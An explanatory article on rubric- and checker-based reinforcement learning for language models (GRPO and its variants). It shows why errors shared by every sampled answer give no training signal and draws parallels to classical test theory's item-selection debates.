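# Rewarding where a model's samples disagree, and the consistent errors this leaves out

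## What does it mean to reward a model where its answers disagree?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore yields different answers on different runs, some better than others. Many developers use this variation for training. They draw several answers to one prompt, score each, and adjust the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of examples to imitate.

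This kind of training compares a model's answers with each other. The comparison shows what to encourage when some answers succeed and others fail, but it gives no signal when every answer fails in the same way, however obvious the failure. A number of recent methods go further and deliberately put most of the weight on the points where a model's answers differ, often dropping the points where they agree. This saves a good deal of computation, but it may miss the mistakes a model makes every time, because its answers agree on those too.

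### Sampling, scoring and comparing

Research papers call one sampled answer a rollout, and the set of answers to one prompt a group. A group often holds eight or sixteen answers. To score them, a developer needs a standard for what makes an answer good.

For mathematics and programming, the standard can be a *checker*, a program that tests the result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes having a model put its final answer to a maths problem in a marked box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, the company ran the model's code against test cases. The only other reward was for correct formatting. During this training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

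Few medical questions have answers that a program can check. For the rest, developers use a *rubric*, a list of requirements usually written for one prompt. Each requirement is a *criterion*, and a second language model, the *judge*, decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a man weighing 65 kilograms has a severe excess of acid in his blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection can harm the patient. One of the seven criteria gives five points for the safe dose, and another gives two for saying what the patient's laboratory value indicates.

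Many rubrics of this sort exist. HealthBench, a widely used test of medical conversations, has 48,562 different criteria, which *Medmarks* (2026) credits to 262 physicians from 60 countries. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checker is a rubric with a single criterion, so whatever holds for rubrics also holds for checkers.

A developer can also score sampled answers against a *reference answer*, a good answer supplied with the prompt. In the simplest version, the judge compares each one with the reference and grades it from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with their rubrics on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. The model trained on reference grades scored 31.7 per cent, and the model trained with rubrics scored 35.9 per cent. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) score without a judge by having the model reason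 about the prompt and then measuring the probability it assigns to each token of the reference answer.

Whatever the standard, each answer ends up with a number, its reward. What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the model. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in which the group's own average serves as the expectation. If a group has *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the *advantage* of answer *i* is

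$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. A larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update. Because the calculation uses only the group's rewards, the advantage measures how an answer compares with the others in the group, not how good it is on its own.

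GRPO has spread quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen methods of training with written criteria or related feedback, and nine of them use GRPO or an extension of it.

### Eight answers and four criteria

In an invented example, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a model what to take for knee pain. The developer samples eight answers, and a judge checks each against four equally weighted criteria.

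| Criterion | Requirement | Answers that pass | Pass rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names a suitable painkiller and its maximum daily dose | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | Lists symptoms that call for a visit to a doctor | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| C | Warns that ibuprofen and similar drugs can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Uses plain language | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

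The *spread* of a criterion is the standard deviation of its scores within the group. For pass-or-fail scores with pass rate *p*, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all pass or all fail. A and B are *contested*, while C and D are *unanimous*.

Suppose the one answer that passes B also passes A. It then meets three criteria and gets a reward of 0.75. Three answers pass A and D and get 0.50, and the remaining four pass only D and get 0.25. The average is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90. Training will favour answers that state the dose, most of all the one that also lists the symptoms.

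The eight advantages stay the same if the developer removes C from the rubric or makes it ten times as important as any other criterion. Every answer fails C, so a heavier weight only shrinks all the differences between answers by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that. *CriPO* (2026) calls criteria that no answer in the group satisfies "unexplored" and counts them among the basic limitations of GRPO. The spread is zero for both C, which the model always fails, and D, which it always passes, so only the pass rate distinguishes them.

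Suppose training succeeds and all eight answers now pass A and B as well as D. The average pass rate on the two contested criteria has risen from 31 to 100 per cent, and no criterion is contested any more. By that measure, training is complete. But none of the answers tells the patient about the bleeding, so each passes only 3 of the 4 criteria on the full rubric. Because all eight rewards are 0.75, all eight advantages are zero, and this prompt provides no further training signal.

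### Errors that every answer shares

The failure on C is a *consistent error*, meaning one that appears in every sampled answer or nearly every one. The definition includes "nearly" because a group is a small sample. If the model gave the warning in one answer out of ten, 43 per cent of groups of eight would still contain no warning (0.9⁸). Zero passes in eight answers therefore suggest a low pass rate but don't show that it is zero, and a developer who wants to know has to sample more answers.

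In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined a stricter notion for questions of fact, the *self-consistent error*. They first take the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable token. If that answer is wrong, they sample fifteen more and test whether every pair of answers is equivalent, meaning that each answer logically implies the other. They call the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers are equivalent, and inconsistent otherwise.

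The eight answers about the knee may well differ in almost everything. Some recommend paracetamol, others ibuprofen, one an ice pack. All of them lack the warning, so the error on C is consistent. But it is not self-consistent, because the answers do not share a meaning. Similarly, in arithmetic, a model may produce eight different wrong results. Tan and colleagues would call these inconsistent errors, even though the model never gets the sum right.

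In GRPO, eight identical mistakes earn the same rewards as eight different ones, and the advantages are zero in both cases. The difference matters when detecting errors by comparing the content of the answers. Comparison easily reveals a problem when one sum gets eight different results, but it can't distinguish a wrong result repeated eight times from a correct one.

### Why designers favour contested items

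An *item* is anything that a developer scores separately: a test question, a criterion, a token of a reference answer or a whole prompt. The main reason to concentrate on contested items is to avoid waste, and it is a good reason as far as it goes. In the example, 16 of the judge's 32 verdicts, those on C and D, do not affect training. Real runs can waste a similar share. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They reported that in 28 to 45 per cent of cases there was no training signal, because all rewards in the group were equal. (Their introduction counts these cases in batches, but their formal definition counts groups.) The usual loss and accuracy curves did not show the problem.

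Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Each training step uses a random sample of answers, so the direction it moves the model is partly signal and partly noise. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that the ratio of signal to noise gets much worse as a prompt's pass rate nears 0 or 100 per cent, for PPO and several other algorithms as well as for GRPO. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound on what a model can learn from a prompt. Much like the spread, this bound peaks at a pass rate of 50 per cent and falls to zero at both ends. A developer therefore gets more learning per unit of computation from A than from C.

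These results concern how much the next training step can achieve, not how much a failure matters, and the two differ most on an item like C. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. The points that a rubric assigns to a criterion express how much it should count, not how strongly it distinguishes the current answers. They estimate how strongly each criterion distinguishes the answers with a statistical model from educational testing, and use the estimate, among other things, to choose which criteria the judge should check. On answers from trained models, they could leave 21 per cent of the criteria unjudged and still obtain advantages that correlated at 95 per cent with those from GRPO with the full rubric. But the correlation would be just as high if the method had skipped C, because a criterion that every answer fails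 adds nothing to the full-rubric advantages either.

Developers now select tokens, rubric criteria and prompts according to disagreement among a model's answers. Xu and colleagues weight the tokens of a reference answer by how much their probability varies from one sampled answer to the next. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, remove newly generated rubric criteria on which all answers score the same and keep those whose scores vary most. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.

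Whether the model can still learn C depends on how often it includes the warning by chance, and on whether the developer's method still checks for the warning when that happens. While every answer omits the warning, comparing answers within the group gives no signal on C, with or without selection, so selection is responsible only for any further effect. Suppose that, some time after the model has mastered A and B, one answer in a group of eight happens to include the warning. If the judge still checks C, this answer scores 1.00 while the other seven score 0.75. Its advantage is +2.65, the largest that a single answer in a group of eight can have, so training pushes hard towards the warning. If the method has dropped C from the rubric by then, the answer scores the same as the others and training does not reinforce the warning.

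## What did test theory learn about choosing questions that separate people?

Long before developers of language models, people who write school and university exams had to choose between questions that divide students and questions that all students get right or all get wrong. They usually write more questions than they need, try them out on a group of students, and use the results to decide which ones to keep. Test theory, the statistical study of exams, supplies the measures for that decision. Most of these measures come from tests designed to rank people, and a question that everyone passes or everyone fails doesn't help with ranking. Later, some educators wanted tests that would show whether students had learned what a course set out to teach, and they disagreed about whether the old measures still made sense.

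### Four measures of a question

In an invented example, eight nursing students take a six-question test on painkillers. Students 1 to 4 each get four questions right, and students 5 to 8 each get two right. Question 6 asks which painkillers are dangerous to take with warfarin, and none of the students knows the answer.

| Question | Students who pass | Pass rate *p* | Variance *p*(1 − *p*) | Spread | *D* | Item-total correlation *r* | Spread × *r* |
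|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Test theorists usually call the pass rate, *p*, a question's *difficulty*, although a high value means an easy question. The variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is the square of the spread, and both depend only on how many students pass, not on which ones.

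The index *D* depends on which students pass. The test author uses total scores to form a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then subtracts the low group's pass rate from the high group's. On Question 2, all four stronger students and two of the four weaker ones pass, so *D* is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. Gordon (1976), in *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination*, attributes the popularity of *D* partly to teachers being able to calculate it without a computer. *D* also favours questions of middling difficulty, because it can reach 1.00 only when exactly half of the students pass. If just one of the eight passes, *D* cannot exceed 0.25, even if that student has the best score in the class.

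The *item-total correlation* is the correlation between passing a question and the total score. For a pass-or-fail question it is

$$r = \frac{M_{\text{pass}} - M}{\sigma_X}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where *M*_pass is the average total score of the students who pass, *M* is the average of all students and σ_X is the standard deviation of the total scores. In the example, *M* is 3 and σ_X is 1. The two students who pass Question 3 both score 4, so *r* is 1 × √(0.25/0.75) = 0.58. A unanimous question has no correlation with anything, because a correlation needs two quantities that vary.

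Questions 1 and 4 have the same pass rate and spread. But only the stronger students pass Question 1, while success on Question 4 is unrelated to the total score. Perhaps the wording of Question 4 is so confusing that students guess.

### What a unanimous question adds to a test

The spread of the total scores comes entirely from contested questions. In 1937, Kuder and Richardson, in *The Theory of the Estimation of Test Reliability*, wrote the variance of the total as the sum of all the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. For any one item, its own variance and its covariances with the other items add up to its covariance with the total, which equals σ_*i* σ_X *r_i*. Adding these up over all items gives σ_X², and dividing by σ_X gives the classical identity

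$$\sigma_X = \sum_i \sigma_i \, r_i$$

The standard deviation of a test's total scores is the sum of each item's spread times its item-total correlation. In the example, the last column of the table adds up to 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00, which is the standard deviation of four scores of 4 and four scores of 2. Questions 5 and 6 add nothing, and deleting them would not change the order of the students.

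Deleting them would also make the test look better. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from chance error. One of the formulas that Kuder and Richardson derived for estimating it is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2 - \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma_X^2}$$

for a test of *n* items. The six-question test has an estimated reliability of only 0.15. Without the erratic Question 4 it would be 0.63, and without Questions 5 and 6 as well it would be 0.75. The first improvement is real, since Question 4 adds noise. The second comes from deleting two questions that did no harm to the ranking, and one of the two is the only question about warfarin.

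Test authors have followed this logic for decades. Hambleton and Jones explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* that someone writing a test to rank people looks for the questions with the highest discrimination, which are usually of medium difficulty. A question counts as poor if it is too easy, too hard or only weakly correlated with the total score. Hambleton and Jones also mention concern for content, so questions were never meant to be chosen on statistics alone.

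### The same question for different people

All of these measures depend on the group tested. Hambleton and Jones note that pass rates are higher in more able groups and that discrimination tends to be higher in more varied ones. Most of a class of pharmacists would answer Question 6 correctly, but in a mixed class of pharmacists and first-year students, it might separate people better than any other question on the test.

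Item response theory tries to separate the question from the group. It gives each person an ability θ and models the probability that a person with that ability passes a given question. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out in detail:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of passing. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. (Birnbaum includes a constant of 1.7 in the exponent, which *a* absorbs here.) If the model fits, *a* and *b* are the same for any group, although the pass rate can differ between groups.

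In this model, the best score is the sum of the *a* values of the questions passed, rather than the number of right answers. Birnbaum shows that this sum contains all the information a set of answers gives about ability. In one deliberately extreme example, two questions have a discrimination of 100 and two have a discrimination of 1. The two strong questions determine nearly the whole ranking of the test takers, and the two weak ones only break ties.

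How much one question contributes to the estimate of a person's ability is its *item information*. For a pass-or-fail question, this is the square of the slope of *P* divided by the variance *P*(1 − *P*). The slope of the logistic curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), so the information is

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A question gives the most information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. With *a* = 1, the information is 0.25 at θ = *b* and only 0.045 for someone three units below. Doubling *a* raises the peak to 1.00 but lowers the information three units below to about 0.01, so a question that discriminates more sharply at its own level gives less information about people far from that level.

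The formula looks like the variance *p*(1 − *p*) from the table, but *P* is the probability that a person of a particular ability answers correctly, while *p* is the pass rate of a whole group. A question can be uninformative about every student in a class but very informative about students two years ahead. Hambleton and Jones give the example of a scholarship test, which should consist of questions that are hard for most candidates. But if everyone in a trial group fails a question, the results show only that its difficulty is probably well above the group's ability. They aren't enough to estimate how hard the question is or how well it discriminates.

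### Should a test of mastery care about variance?

In the 1960s, educators began to promote *criterion-referenced* tests, which compare a student with a fixed standard of performance rather than with other students. ("Criterion" here means that standard, not a line in a rubric.) A driving examiner, for example, wants to know whether a candidate can stop safely at a junction, even if every other candidate that day could do it too.

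Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that variability is irrelevant to criterion-referenced tests. As Gordon summarises their position, the traditional indices count a question as good only if scores on it vary, but on a criterion-referenced test a question may be very good even if everyone answers it correctly. Suppose a nursing course teaches the maximum daily dose of paracetamol so well that every student knows it. A test author who selects questions by variance will drop the question on that dose, and the test will no longer show that the course succeeded in teaching it. The author will also drop a question on a danger the course never covered, because everyone fails it, so selecting by variance tends to remove the topics that were taught best and worst.

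Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this position an error. Woodson argued that a question may have no variance in a particular sample, but must have some in the population the test was designed for. In *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, Woodson made the point using a "range of interest" along the measured characteristic, within which the classical statistics are valid.

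The two sides agree more than they seem to. A question that untaught, half-taught and expert nurses all pass at the same rate cannot show whether anyone has learned anything, and Popham and Husek would presumably not want to keep it. Woodson accepts that a lack of variance in one class is no reason to discard a question. But an author who can try the questions on only one class cannot tell whether a question that everyone in the class answers the same way would vary in a wider population. An author who selects questions by that class's statistics therefore makes the mistake Popham and Husek complained of, even if Woodson is right in principle. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, observed that by then there were several different answers to some of the questions Popham and Husek had raised.

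One answer was to choose questions by judging their content. Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, argues that whether a test covers its subject properly depends on the questions, not on how people respond to them. Someone defines the subject, and qualified judges decide whether the questions represent it. On that view, Question 6 belongs in the test because nurses need to know about warfarin, however many of them answer it correctly.

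Linn also shows that a high failure rate can come from a fault in the question, so someone has to look at the question to find the cause. In a study of American fifth-graders, only 67 per cent passed a multiple-choice question that asked them to identify a rectangle, but 87 per cent could draw one when an interviewer named it. The question hid the rectangle inside a larger figure and labelled its corners with letters, and many children did not know the notation. When the interviewer had children find and trace the rectangle first, all of them went on to pick the right letters.

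### Measuring change instead of spread

A second answer was to keep the statistics but change the comparison. In 1966, Cox and Vargas proposed giving the same questions before and after a course and subtracting the first pass rate from the second. A question with a large difference is *instructionally sensitive*, meaning performance on it reflects the teaching. If nobody passes Question 6 before a lesson on drug interactions and seven of the eight students pass it afterwards, the pre-test to post-test index is 0.88. The index *D* is zero before the lesson and cannot exceed 0.25 after it, because only one student fails. The new index in effect compares students across a wider population, both taught and untaught, which is close to what Woodson asked for.

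Selecting questions by the change from pre-test to post-test does pick different questions from selecting by *D*. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, report that Cox and Vargas found only a fairly low correlation between the two indices, and that selection for ranking would have discarded some questions that were effective for testing mastery. Gordon later compared both indices with a third, the difference in pass rate between experts and novices, using each to select the best half of 240 true-false questions and 60 multiple-choice questions on educational measurement. No two indices shared more than 45 per cent of their variance. The selections overlapped significantly on the true-false questions but not on the multiple-choice ones. The resulting tests did not differ significantly in reliability, so selecting by change did not clearly reduce it, though with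 only 60 multiple-choice questions Gordon could easily have missed a modest reduction.

Selecting questions by change can also discard useful ones. If nobody can answer Question 6 before or after the lesson on drug interactions, its index is zero, whether the lesson failed or no teaching could help with that question. An author who selects by the index would discard the question in both cases, and in the first would lose evidence that the lesson had failed.

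van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, lists further faults. The index needs two rounds of testing, it depends on who takes part, and it gives only a rough overall picture of how well a question discriminates. Van der Linden proposes using the item information at the *mastery score* instead, the point on the ability scale at which a student counts as having mastered the subject. This fits the purpose better, because the author keeps the questions that best separate students just above the line from those just below it, even if the present class is nowhere near. The author still needs some results from people who are near it to estimate *a* and *b*.

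### How selection changed one examination

The worry about content would matter little if questions on every topic discriminated equally well. Cox (1964), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Item Selection Techniques*, tested whether they do, using 379 multiple-choice questions from natural science examinations at Michigan State University. Three judges sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they required, from recalling knowledge to analysing a problem. From the results of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, Cox selected the 100 most discriminating questions for each sex, using *D* to compare the top and bottom 27 per cent of students. He then repeated the selection within the high-scoring and low-scoring 27 per cent of each sex. Some of the resulting mixes, in percentages, were as follows.

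| Kind of question | All 379 | Selected for men | Selected for women | Selected for high-scoring men | Selected for high-scoring women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 27 | 22 | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Comprehension | 29 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 41 |
| Application | 24 | 21 | 27 | 29 | 23 |
| Analysis | 20 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 13 |

A random draw of 100 questions from the 379 would typically move a category's share by three or four points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The rise in comprehension questions for men and the halving of analysis questions for high-scoring men are probably too large to be chance. Cox also tried an index designed not to favour questions of medium difficulty. For men, 80 of the 100 questions selected with this index were the same as before, and comprehension still rose to 38 per cent, so a preference for medium difficulty does not explain the shift.

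This happened because some kinds of question discriminated better on average. Among high-scoring men, analysis questions had the lowest average discrimination, and selection left few of them in the test. Cox's results show that selection can change the balance of a test's content without anyone intending it, though no category disappeared. He did not study unanimous questions separately.

Cox proposed fixing the number of questions for each category in advance and picking the most discriminating ones within it. Stephen Ivens did much the same in 1970 with a statistics course. According to Dziuban and Vickery, he wrote six questions for each of ten teaching objectives and chose two for each by their change from pre-test to post-test, so no objective could drop out. But even if a test reserves ten places for questions on drug interactions, a question that everyone fails still ranks last among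 the candidates for those places.

### When high discrimination is a fault

Masters (1988) argues in *Item discrimination: when more is worse* that high discrimination can be a symptom of bias. Suppose a mathematics test includes a question on a topic that only the advanced class has covered. The students in that class are better at mathematics anyway, and they have also seen the material, so nearly all of them pass and nearly all the others fail. The question gets an excellent discrimination index, but it partly measures which class a student was in.

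This happens when a question depends on a second characteristic that the test's author does not want to measure but that correlates positively with the ability being tested. Besides the opportunity to learn, Masters names the opportunity to answer and skill at taking tests. For example, a question at the end of a long paper may separate students well because only the faster ones reach it. Test authors who treat the most discriminating questions as the best will tend to collect such questions. Weighting questions by their discrimination, as Birnbaum's score does, can make the bias worse.

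Masters's argument implies that the discrimination index does not distinguish an unusually good question from one that gives some test-takers an unwanted advantage. An exceptionally high value is therefore a reason to check the question, just as a pass rate of zero is, though the argument does not imply that discriminating questions are usually bad.

### From test takers to sampled answers

Most of this applies to language models if each sampled answer takes the place of a test taker and each rubric criterion takes the place of a question. The identity for the standard deviation still holds. In the earlier example of the patient on warfarin, the criterion on the dose accounts for 65 per cent of the standard deviation of the rewards, the criterion on symptoms for 35 per cent, and the criterion on the missing warning for none. Masters's warning applies too. If longer answers tend to meet more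 criteria, any criterion that really measures length will correlate well with the total reward.

The comparison is weaker if the developer wants to assess the model rather than the answer. Test takers' scores differ partly because their abilities do. Classical test theory treats each score as the sum of an error and a true score, which is the average the person would get over many equivalent tests. Eight answers from one model are more like eight attempts by the same person. The ability is the same each time, so in test theory all the variation between them is error. An examiner would average out this variation, but GRPO depends on it. When some answers meet a criterion and others don't, the developer learns that the model sometimes meets it, but not whether a better model would meet it more often.

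This also limits the use of Woodson's reply. An examiner who suspects that a question everyone answers the same way would vary in a wider population can give it to more advanced students. One model's answers to one prompt are about as narrow a sample as there could be, and drawing more of them does not widen the range of ability. If the model never gives a particular warning, a developer needs answers from elsewhere, such as a stronger model or a physician, to find variance on it. Training also ranks the answers at every step, but its goal is for every answer to pass, just as the goal of a course is for every student to pass. Popham and Husek's objection therefore fits training better than it fits an examination for ranking students.

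An item's contribution to a test is its spread times its correlation with the total, so spread alone is not discrimination, although papers on training often use the word for it. Questions 1 and 4 show that two items with the same spread can contribute very different amounts. Yazdani and colleagues use a model from item response theory, so they estimate discrimination in the test theorist's sense. Shao and colleagues select criteria by spread alone, without checking whether the answers that pass are better in other respects. If a judge decided a criterion by tossing a coin, about half of the answers would pass, so the spread would be close to its maximum and the criterion would be among the first to be kept.

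## Why does training learn nothing where all answers agree?

In training, the spread in answers' scores on a criterion limits how much that criterion can change the model, for much the same mathematical reason that the spread in scores on a test question limits how much the question can add to the ranking. A criterion that every answer fails has no spread, so it doesn't change the model.

### From rewards to covariances

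A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers written together as θ. For a given prompt, the model produces answer *y* with probability π(*y*). Each answer has a direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its log-probability fastest:

$$s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

Statisticians call this the score, but it has nothing to do with marks, so "direction" is a less confusing name. Training tries to raise the average reward, and the *policy gradient* is the change in parameters that raises it fastest:

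$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[R\,s]$$

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them. The average direction is therefore zero: E[*s*] = ∇1 = 0. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use this fact to write the policy gradient as a covariance:

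$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R\,s] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(R, s)$$

A covariance stays the same if every reward goes up or down by the same amount, so only differences between rewards matter.

With a rubric, the reward is a weighted sum *R* = Σ *w_j x_j*, where *x_j* is 1 if the answer passes criterion *j* and 0 if it fails. Covariances add up, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_j w_j\, \text{Cov}(x_j, s), \qquad \|\text{Cov}(x_j, s)\| \le \sigma_j \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

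Here σ_*j* is the spread of criterion *j*, and the inequality is the standard Cauchy–Schwarz bound on a covariance. The square root is the same for every criterion, because it depends only on the model and the prompt. If no answer ever passes a criterion, σ_*j* is zero, the covariance is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. The same is true of a criterion that every answer passes. (The classical identity for a test's standard deviation splits up in the same way, into one term per question.)

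These formulas average over every answer the model could give, while a developer has only a group of eight or sixteen answers. But the same reasoning works with group averages. Han and Hu show that the update in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is an unbiased estimate of the covariance, apart from a constant factor. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) explains that the update cancels directions equally present in high-reward and low-reward answers and keeps those more common in the better answers. All eight answers about the painful knee omit the warning about bleeding, so the update does nothing to correct the omission.

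### No passes, one pass or four

When the whole reward is pass or fail, the update has a particularly simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the group-standard-deviation identity. Suppose *k* of *G* answers pass. The average reward is μ = *k*/*G* and the spread is σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. Every passing answer has the advantage (1 − μ)/σ, and every failing answer has −μ/σ. If s̄₊ is the average direction of the passing answers and s̄₋ that of the failing ones, the GRPO update is

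$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The last step uses μ(1 − μ) = σ². Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its update is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). Here are the numbers for a group of eight.

| Answers that pass | GRPO advantage of a pass | GRPO advantage of a failure | Factor in GRPO, σ | Factor in Dr. GRPO, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
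| 0 of 8 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Going from four passes to one cuts the factor by a third in GRPO and by more than half in Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives rare successes relatively more influence than Dr. GRPO does, but when there are no successes, both methods give an update of zero. DAPO's filter discards only groups with σ = 0, which would not have changed the model anyway.

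Bay and Yearick describe σ as the exact size of the update, which is true in their one-parameter model because s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals one there. In a real model, this difference varies too. With a single pass, s̄₊ is the direction of one answer, including every incidental detail of its wording. If the eight directions were equally long and at right angles to each other, the GRPO update would be just as long with one pass as with four, though much of it would be noise. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the corresponding factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the average over all possible answers, where these details cancel out. The update is still exactly zero when *k* = 0.

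A rubric with several criteria gives a sum of such terms. If σ_*R* is the standard deviation of the total rewards, the GRPO update is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_j w_j\, \sigma_j^2\, (\bar{s}_{j+} - \bar{s}_{j-})$$

where the sum runs over the contested criteria. For the patient on warfarin, *w_j*σ_*j*² is 0.063 for criterion A (the dose), 0.027 for B (the symptoms) and zero for C (the warning) and D (plain language).

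### How often does a whole group agree?

If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers get the same verdict is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate *p* | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that gets a problem right one time in twenty thus learns nothing from it in two out of three groups of eight.

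Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how many of Llama-3.1-8B's 64 answers to each problem were right. They estimated that 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight answers, and 17 per cent with groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43 per cent, close to the formula's estimate.

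These percentages also count problems that the model always solves, so they do not measure how common consistent errors are. In Big-Math, Llama solved 7.2 per cent of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0 per cent in none. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as out of reach for groups of any size. But according to the table, a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so the true share is probably smaller.

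With rubrics, it is less common for all the rewards in a group to be equal, because some criterion usually separates the answers. But the answers often all pass or all fail an individual criterion. *RuACT* (2026) followed the medical training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and recorded 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group. Every answer failed in 25 per cent of these cases and every answer passed in 36 per cent, so 61 per cent contributed nothing to the update. Three quarters of the groups had at least one criterion that every answer failed and at least one that every answer passed. A developer who looks only for groups with equal rewards will miss this, because the prompt still produces an update from the other criteria.

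### Vanishing gradients

The general theorem is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero with the spread of its rewards, however low the average reward is. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R]\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

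where *L* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. (The covariance argument gives a bound proportional to σ itself, which is tighter when σ is small.) They proved a similar result for PPO.

Reinforcement learning can stall even when it doesn't depend on the model happening to sample a correct answer. Razin and colleagues tested this on small classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels and then, for some inputs, rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised learning, which trains a model directly on correct answers, did so quickly. In a simplified mathematical setting,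 they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial spread in rewards, while supervised learning needs time proportional to at most ln(1/σ). Making σ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the lower bound for reinforcement learning by a hundred but adds only a fixed amount to the upper bound for supervised learning.

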